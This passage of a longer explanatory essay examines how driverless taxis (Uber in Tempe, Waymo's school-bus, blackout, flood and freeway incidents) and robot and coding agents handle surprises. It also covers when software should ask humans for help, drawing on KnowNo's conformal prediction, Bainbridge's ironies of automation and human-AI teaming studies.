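The games also make revision easier. A player can restart a level, so there are no permanent dead ends like the flat tyre on the short road, and acting on a wrong theory wastes only moves. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one well-chosen test can refute a theory for good, which was not true of the stiff locks in the Box Task.

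The designers also kept only games that at least two people had finished in half an hour or less using everyday ideas. Every game therefore has an explanation that a newcomer can find by playing. The team looking for Deep Space 1's lost sensor message had no assurance that they could find an explanation.

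## Driverless taxis on public roads

A car on a public road can't undo the result of acting on a wrong theory, as a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games can by restarting a level. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

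The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software's list of possible explanations did not include the right one. Uber had put a human operator behind the wheel to catch such failures, but she was looking at her phone and looked up too late.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel. Since September 2025 its cars have driven past stopped school buses, blocked junctions during a power cut, entered floodwater and driven into closed freeway lanes. Waymo filed recalls for most of these failures with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. A recall of driverless taxis usually means new software or limits on where the cars may go, and they can stay in service.

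### A bus that seemed to be waiting

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has swung out its stop arm, a sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to describe a defect.

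The software had to keep the car stopped for a school bus that was loading, which could conflict with a second requirement to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions in a release dated 20 August, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes predicted that the bus was waiting for the car, and the car moved off to let the bus through.

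The software's model already included the bus and its signals, but the software misread what the bus driver wanted. A bus may be stationary because its driver is trying to leave or because the driver wants traffic to stop. The stop arm should have ruled out the first explanation, because a driver who is trying to leave has no reason to extend it. The car could not learn of its mistake from the result either, because it had correctly predicted that moving would take it out of the bus's way. Opus similarly finished the first level of ka59 with a false idea of what a click does.

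People found the mistake by looking at many incidents together. Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and traced the cause in October. NHTSA opened its own investigation that month after a media report of a single incident. Since the cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought other incidents were very likely. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that gave staying stopped priority over clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations resulting from the fault and no collisions. It formally recalled 3,067 cars in December, when all of them already had the update.

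But cars kept passing school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

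A car can pass a stopped school bus for several reasons, and the update mainly addressed one of them. In a January 2026 case, the software correctly stopped the car, but a person then gave it the wrong answer.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

Waymo's cars can request remote assistance from people who answer questions but do not steer the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents do not watch the cars continuously. They respond when the software requests information, and the software can use or reject their advice.

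NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened in Austin at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
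4. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth human driver passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo car.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

There was no crash. The software had the right explanation on its list, stopped safely while it was unsure, and asked a human agent about the point that mattered. The agent's answer then turned a correct stop into a violation. The NTSB has not said why the agent gave that answer. Four drivers had already passed the bus by then, and an agent who saw them might have taken that as a sign that the bus was not loading.

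How far should an answer like this move the software's belief? Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cameras gave a probability of 0.9 that the signals were active, and that agents get such questions wrong one time in 50. Bayes' rule then gives

P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

If agents are wrong one time in ten, the result rises to 0.5. Even 0.16 is far too high for a driver to go past a bus that may have children in front of it, when waiting takes less than a minute. The "No" was also surprising, with a probability of about 0.12 under the first set of numbers. A system that can reject advice could treat such a disagreement as a reason to keep waiting or to ask somebody else. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer against its camera data.

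Senator Edward Markey, who investigated remote assistance in early 2026, was particularly critical of Waymo's use of agents abroad. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of these agents work in the Philippines, and that no other company that answered him uses overseas staff. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin worked in the United States. A slow connection probably did not cause the error either, since Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its American centres at about 150 milliseconds.

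### Seven thousand dark signals

Three weeks before the Austin incident, remote assistance had failed in a different way. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major streets. Waymo's software was already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

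However, a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it should go. During the blackout these requests spiked, a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the jams. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocking emergency vehicles.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, and in February 2026 it had 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports the same number of agents, citing the company's reply to Senator Markey. How often the cars request help matters as much, but that figure is missing. Markey's office asked seven companies for it, and according to School Bus Fleet, all seven refused to provide it.

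Invented numbers can still show why one agent per 43 cars may be plenty on most days and far too few in a blackout. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars sends the staff a question every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. The staff then receive an average of 25 questions a minute, enough to keep 25 people busy. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of questions in any minute follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here 5. The chance of 70 or more questions in a given minute is less than one in a trillion.

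Suppose the power fails in one city and 400 cars reach dark traffic signals within the same five minutes. If each car sends a confirmation request, that adds 80 requests a minute to the usual 25.

| | If each answer takes one minute | If each takes two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions arriving per minute | 105 | 105 |
| Questions 70 agents can answer per minute | 70 | 35 |
| Questions waiting after five minutes | 175 | 350 |
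| Extra time needed to clear the queue | 4 minutes | 35 minutes |

If each answer took two minutes, 20 agents would still be free on an ordinary day, but in the blackout a short delay would grow to more than half an hour.

A blackout can overwhelm the agents even if their number grows in proportion to the fleet. When cars request help independently, fluctuations in the number of requests grow only with the square root of the number of cars, so a larger fleet needs fewer agents per car. A blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to request help at the same time, so the peak grows in direct proportion to the number of cars there.

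Judging by Waymo's own total, the timing of the questions probably mattered more than the amount of work. If the cars had asked a one-minute question at every one of the 7,000 signals they crossed, 70 agents could have answered them all in 100 minutes. That would have been easy to handle if spread over a whole day, so either the questions arrived close together or they took much longer than a minute to answer.

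One delay can also cause another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An agent might have to free one particular car before any of the rest could move, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Smith was writing before Waymo had published its account, and he warned that he was speculating. He suggested that companies lack good ways of sorting requests when there are more than the staff can handle. He also guessed that the agents did answer, but the software rejected all their suggestions.

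A car's behaviour while it waits for a reply also matters. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck must remain safe if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Aurora was describing its own design, and a taxi stuck in a jammed junction may have nowhere to pull over.

People got the traffic moving again. Police officers directed cars by hand at some junctions, while Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to park and returned them to its depots in waves. The company then began giving its software more information about regional power cuts, so that cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was small, and conceded that they needed adjusting now that the service was larger.

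The update lets the software link the dark signals to a common cause, the power cut. Software that treats each signal separately has no more reason to predict the second dark signal than the first. With information about the power cut, it should predict the second and has less need to request help. Each car's list of explanations had been good enough for a single junction, but Waymo's planning had underestimated how many cars would need the same help at once.

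### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept driving. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car off the road.

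Here the software represented the danger and detected it, but chose a poor action. Waymo described the defect, which affected 3,791 cars, as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, but in deep water it only delays the moment when the car loses control. After that, as with the flat tyre on the short road, no new plan will help. A car that can't determine how deep the water is should therefore stop while it still can.

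On the same day, people at Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This first correction did not change how the software reacted to water. Remote Agent's team had dealt with some of that software's known flaws in the same way, by avoiding the situations that would expose them. Such limits work only if somebody can predict where the trouble will be. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, Texas Public Radio reports.

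### Cones on the freeway

Waymo began running driverless taxis on California's freeways in November 2025 (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Within a year it had suspended the service twice because its cars kept entering lanes closed to traffic. Waymo described the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cover the autumn incidents.

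| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What people did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past signs for closed ramps into planned work zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
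| June | | Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, began installing new software on the 16th and began returning to freeways on the 25th |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a work zone on Route 101 near San Francisco | |
| 6 November | One car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic | Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Waymo added further limits |
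| 11 November | | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars |

Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

Waymo said that in the seven entries in May, the software had failed to recognise the work zone "and/or" given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The first fault is a failure to interpret the cones, whereas the second is a misjudgement of which danger is worse, as when a car enters a work zone it has recognised, perhaps to keep clear of a merging lorry. One passenger recalled that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026), which suggests that the software had at least detected a problem.

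The June update addressed both faults. It made cars better at recognizing work zones, ranked work zones above other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a work zone. These changes may well have prevented some entries, but nobody outside the company can tell how many, because Waymo has not published how often its cars meet a closed lane and respond correctly.

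Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that driverless cars rely on detailed maps made beforehand, which a sudden change to the road can contradict. The cars then have to interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures for themselves. Infobae also reports that on 6 November, three days before the last three entries, Waymo had tried to reduce its cars' exposure to closures. By then Waymo knew what kind of surprise to expect, but it still did not exclude every place where it could happen.

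### Police who slow the traffic

The incident on 6 November involved a California Highway Patrol "traffic break", which no map could have included. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can get past. This opens a gap ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo car tried to overtake, and Rivers reports that it drove briefly on to the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

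In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Mack Hogan remembers meeting a traffic break soon after he moved to California. He had no idea what it was, but he saw police officers swerving in front of him with their lights on, guessed that they did not want him to pass, and stayed behind. He coped without identifying the manoeuvre because he knew enough about the police to work out what they wanted.

Waymo has not said how its software classified the patrol cars. If it treated them as slow vehicles, overtaking was a reasonable plan based on the wrong explanation, and replanning when the first lane closed would only have sent the car to look for another gap. It might instead have recognised the emergency lights but had no suitable rule for a patrol car moving with the traffic. An outsider can't tell from a video which of these happened, just as someone in the corridor could not tell why the delivery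 robot had turned round.

Hogan expects driverless cars to learn such customs through successive recalls, much as people learn them through experience. The comparison is slightly too generous to the cars, because Hogan behaved correctly the first time and needed experience only to learn the manoeuvre's name and purpose.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles took a harder view, with its spokesman telling Kelety that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo is meanwhile testing on freeways outside California with trained specialists behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a permanent remedy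 when it announced the November recall. As with the floods, the temporary remedy was to keep the cars away from the hazard.

### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November for a fault that it had already corrected. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes the crash that led to it. In May 2026, a Waymo car reached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. It recognised the signal to stop and halted before the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo says this is the only crash it has linked to the fault.

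A person in that position would remember the officer. A program could do the same if it kept probabilities for things it could not currently detect, as in a partially observable Markov decision process. Suppose it gave a 95 per cent probability that the order to stop was still in force when a lorry blocked its view. It would now detect no officer whether or not the order still applied. The likelihood of that observation is 1 in both cases, so losing sight of the officer is no evidence that he has waved the car on, and the probability stays at 95 per cent. It might then fall gradually, since officers eventually wave people on.

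Waymo found that its software did not adequately retain an order once the person giving it was out of sight. The fault resembles the one in Tempe eight years earlier, when Uber's software disregarded a pedestrian's earlier movements each time it relabelled her. Both programs had received the information they needed but failed to use it. Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November, the same day one of its cars tried to get past the Highway Patrol.

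### Fewer crashes per mile

Despite these incidents, Waymo's crash record appears to be much better than human drivers'. Rivers repeats the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. In an earlier comparison, published in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, found that over 56.7 million miles the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads.

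The human crash rate is harder to measure for such a comparison, because drivers leave many minor crashes unreported and taxis use different streets at different hours from the average car. A 2024 study avoided some of these problems by using insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars generated two injury claims and nine property damage claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re calculated that human drivers would have generated 26 injury claims and 78 property damage claims over the same distance. Waymo employees helped write that study too, so it was not fully independent, but Swiss Re had its own claims data, and an insurer has good reason to get such estimates right.

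Driverless taxis can have a low crash rate and still make a series of strange mistakes. Most driving consists of familiar situations, and a computer that never gets drunk, tired or distracted should do well in them. The rate also counts only crashes. According to NHTSA, on 23 January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. That counts as a crash, although any driver might face the same hazard. The 11 entries into closed freeway lanes do not raise the crash rate because none ended in a collision.

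Eleven harmless entries also do not show that such entries are safe. If each had a 5 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 57 per cent chance (0.95¹¹) that none of the 11 did. California's regulator was concerned about this risk to road workers, which a count of past crashes can miss.

Human drivers often break the same rules, however, so it would be unfair to judge the cars by their violations alone. In Austin, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car. School Bus Fleet cites a national survey that put illegal passes of school buses at about 39.3 million in a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, which works out to about one illegal pass for every 84,000 miles. At two million miles a week, Waymo's 12 citations in the autumn of 2025 come to about one for every 1.2 million miles.

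That comparison favors Waymo too much, because police do not cite every violation, while the survey estimated all of them. A better measure would be illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, but nobody appears to have published it. Still, a gap of about 14 to 1 makes it quite possible that Waymo's cars were illegally passing buses less often than people do, even while the fault was active. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the December recall.

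Waymo's cars run shared software, so their mistakes cluster. A single misreading can appear across the fleet within weeks, or in seven cars on the same day, as it did in May. Human drivers pass school buses for many separate reasons, and correcting one driver doesn't change the others. Software updates can spread a correction as quickly as a mistake, but they also mean that a crash rate from past miles describes earlier versions of the software. The cars that drove past school buses in September 2025 had been running a different version in July.

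## When software should stop and ask a person

Waymo has not published the rule its cars use to decide when to send a question to remote staff. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, describes such a rule for robots. Its planner, KnowNo, asks a person whenever it can't narrow its options down to one. The user sets what share of tasks may go wrong, and KnowNo calculates from past cases how unsure it can be before it has to ask.

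Its language model, PaLM 2, is long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But newer robot planners still use the same method, conformal prediction, to set their thresholds.

### Two bowls and a microwave

One test instruction was "place the bowl in the microwave", given when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl were both on the counter. KnowNo handles it in four steps:

1. The language model reads a written description of the scene and proposes four actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
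2. The language model gives each option a confidence, and the confidences add up to 1.
3. The program discards every option whose confidence is below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person picks the right one, or stops the robot if it isn't among them.

The fifth option is a catch-all hypothesis. If it is correct and passes the threshold, the person names the missing action, much as the technician named the painted door.

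A guessed threshold would be unreliable, because options that a language model rates at 0.9 confidence may be right far less than 90 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from calibration cases, which are past situations with known right answers. Suppose the designers have 19 such cases and accept an error limit of 10 per cent.

1. For each case, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right option. A confidence of 0.9 in the right option gives a score of 0.1.
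2. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. With N cases and an error limit of ε, they take the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9, so they take the 18th smallest.
4. Suppose that score is 0.75. From then on, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75, or 0.25.

| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Something else | What the robot does |
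|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Keeps two options and asks |
| "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Keeps one option and acts |

The new situation also has an error score, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the right answer. If the situation comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. The robot discards the right option only if the new score is larger than the 18th smallest old score, which puts it in 19th or 20th place. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent.

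This argument holds even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of their content, KnowNo still met its target by asking for help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67.

The 10 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. With only 19 cases, there is about a one in twelve chance that the true error rate is above 20 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that the limit would hold for 99 per cent of possible sets.

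In longer tasks, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo therefore treats a whole run as one case and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step.

### How much help KnowNo saved

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that keeps options, starting with the most likely, until their confidences add up to a chosen total. They tuned the simpler method so that both picked the right actions equally often.

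| | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot: KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot: simpler method | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot: never asking | 51% | 0 |
| Sorting food: KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food: simpler method | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food: never asking | 38% | 0 |

Across all the experiments, the reported reduction in human help was 10 to 24 per cent. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right action 87 per cent of the time, just above its target of 85 per cent. The robot completed a smaller share of its tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the arm can carry it out.

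KnowNo still asked at least one question in 92 per cent of the food-sorting runs. The instructions were ambiguous on purpose, but few people would want a robot that asked for help so often. Later work has concentrated on reducing the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options get past the threshold, and reports substantially fewer requests for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model first list what the person might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the possible actions under each one. This makes the model less overconfident about tasks the robot can't do, and the robot asks less often.

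### When the kitchen changes

The 10 per cent limit depends on new situations resembling the calibration cases. Suppose the designers calibrated the robot in an office where every plastic bowl was safe to heat, and it now works in a home where one plastic bowl has a metal rim. When someone tells the robot to heat the plastic bowl, its language model gives that action a confidence of 0.85. Only one option remains, so the robot doesn't ask.

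KnowNo asks for help when several options have similar confidence scores, which is different from asking when something is strange. The catch-all option helps only if the language model assigns it a high enough score. The written description of the scene may not mention the rim, and Ren and colleagues list this dependence on a complete description as part of the method's main limitation.

The overall error rate also rises. If one situation in five is new in this way, and the right option passes the threshold in only half of those, the robot keeps the right option in 82 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) instead of 90.

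Statisticians have tried to repair the guarantee by reweighting the calibration cases. *ENCP* (2026), a paper on robots that follow directions given in words, cites work on "covariate shift", in which the mix of situations changes but the right answer to each stays the same. If wet bowls made up 10 per cent of the calibration cases and make up 30 per cent of cases in the new home, each wet-bowl case counts three times as much as before. But if no calibration case had a metal rim, there is no such case to reweight, which is the zero-prior problem again.

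Adaptive methods adjust the threshold during use. A robot with a 10 per cent error limit might lower its threshold by 0.09 after each mistake, so that it asks more often, and raise it by 0.01 after each success. The two adjustments balance when one case in ten is a mistake. This can keep the long-run error rate near the limit even when conditions change, but the robot has to make mistakes first and find out about them. Such mistakes may be acceptable in sorting food, but not if they involve driving into a flood. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) cites attempts to extend conformal prediction to changed conditions in driving and in robots that work alongside people.

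*INSIGHT* (2025), which also trains robots to call for help, tests its method with objects the robot has not seen before. In a further test, the researchers added data from the changed conditions to the original data, so the objects were no longer new. This restores the conditions for the guarantee, but only after someone has encountered the surprise and recorded it.

### What a question is worth

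KnowNo limits how often the robot makes a mistake, but its threshold doesn't depend on how serious each mistake would be. Unless the user set separate limits, the robot would need the same confidence to choose between two brands of soda as between a plastic bowl and a metal one. A simple rule from decision theory accounts for seriousness by having the robot ask when the expected loss avoided is greater than the burden of asking.

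Let p be the probability that the robot's planned action is wrong, L the loss if it acts wrongly, and c the cost of a question. If the person always answers correctly, the robot should ask when pL > c. If the person is wrong with probability e and the robot always follows the answer, asking changes the chance of a mistake from p to e, and the rule becomes

(p − e) L > c

Suppose a wrong bowl causes $200 of damage and a question costs $1 of somebody's time.

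| Chance that the robot is wrong | Chance that the person is wrong | Expected loss avoided | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | $20 | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | $10 | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | $0 | No |
| 2% | 5% | −$6 | No |

In the last row, asking does harm. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that e is zero, and Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. The remote agent's answer in Austin shows the harm an error can do. Software can reduce the risk by weighing the answer against its own evidence instead of simply obeying it. If its probabilities are accurate, using the answer this way does no harm on average.

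The other quantities are uncertain too. The cost c rises when many machines ask at once, as in the San Francisco blackout. A checker who is right 95 per cent of the time overall may do worse on the questions that reach them, because software tends to ask about the hard cases. The robot estimates p from its own model, and it underestimates p for the bowl with the metal rim, so it follows the rule and goes ahead without asking.

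### People who watch machines

Most systems rely on human-in-the-loop checking, in which a person confirms, corrects or supplies a decision before or while the software acts. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why this can fail. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks include handling rare emergencies, and watching a machine is poor preparation for them.

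Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also lose skills they don't use, and they need time to understand a situation. People who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to step in quickly doesn't have that time.

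A robot that calls for help solves the first problem, because nobody has to watch it. But it makes the last problem worse, because the person who responds knows almost nothing about the situation at first. The Remote Agent ground team had been following their spacecraft closely when its engine failed to stop, whereas Waymo's human remote agents start afresh with each question.

Bainbridge's advice on unknown faults still applies. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends training operators in general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

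### Are two heads better than one?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

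On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better alone, the combination beat both partners (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which people saw the AI's answer and then gave their own:

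| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. People who knew birds came close to 95 per cent by choosing well when to trust the AI. On the reviews, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the software.

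Those misjudgements include both over-reliance, which means accepting a suggestion without looking for further information, and under-reliance, which means ignoring good suggestions out of distrust. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, found that explanations went with better joint results in studies that told people afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse results in studies that did not, which may explain the lack of an average effect. The reanalysis can't establish cause, but people plausibly learn when to trust a system by finding out when it was wrong.

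Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

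Neither analysis shows that human checking is useless in an open world. In nearly all the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision, usually on routine cases like those the AI was built for. The average is therefore weak evidence about a system that handles such cases alone and asks a person only about unfamiliar ones, where the person may well decide better than the software. The bird results suggest that this division of work could succeed, provided the software can tell which cases are unfamiliar.

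### What coding agents ask

Language-model agents now provide evidence from everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. These were its most common reasons for stopping:

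| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The most common reason resembles KnowNo's rule, because the agent still has more than one option. Anthropic takes the extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A simpler explanation is that complex tasks involve more decisions, so even an agent that asked about a fixed share of them at random would ask more often. A better test would be whether the agent asks more often when its next action would have been wrong.

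Users change how they check the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They are moving from approving actions to monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people do badly, but the interruptions show that they are still paying attention.

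Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Under the rule for asking, a large share of the software's questions should be about those few actions. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations to check its classifications.

OpenAI's figures from September 2026 are for harder tasks, ones that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half of those its agents completed successfully over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering. The figure doesn't separate cases where the agent asked from cases where a researcher noticed a mistake. This difference matters for surprises, because an agent can ask only about problems it has detected.

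Researchers' attention is also becoming scarcer. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if the researchers only supervised, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

### Sand ripples on Mars

An agent on Mars cannot ask for help mid-drive, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive, so engineers have to check its plans beforehand. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

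Claude used orbital images and slope data to plot a series of waypoints, then criticised and revised the route. Before sending the commands to Mars, JPL's engineers ran them through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers needed to make only minor changes to Claude's route. In one place, where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, they divided it more finely because pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as happened to an earlier one, Spirit, in 2009.

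The engineers could check Claude's plan against evidence that Claude lacked, and they had time and long experience of driving rovers. They estimate that planning with Claude will take half as long, which suggests that checking a route is much quicker than drawing one. Two drives are too few to show how often the check would catch a serious mistake.

### An agent that argues against itself

Software can also look for its own mistakes before it calls a person. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, describe an agent that must split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. If the agent looks only for confirming evidence, as Wason's participants did, it can verify the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by text message.

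Their program, BLACKSWAN, holds back every action that would change something and puts it through three stages:

1. **Expect.** The agent states what the action should achieve, such as charging everyone who came to dinner an equal share.
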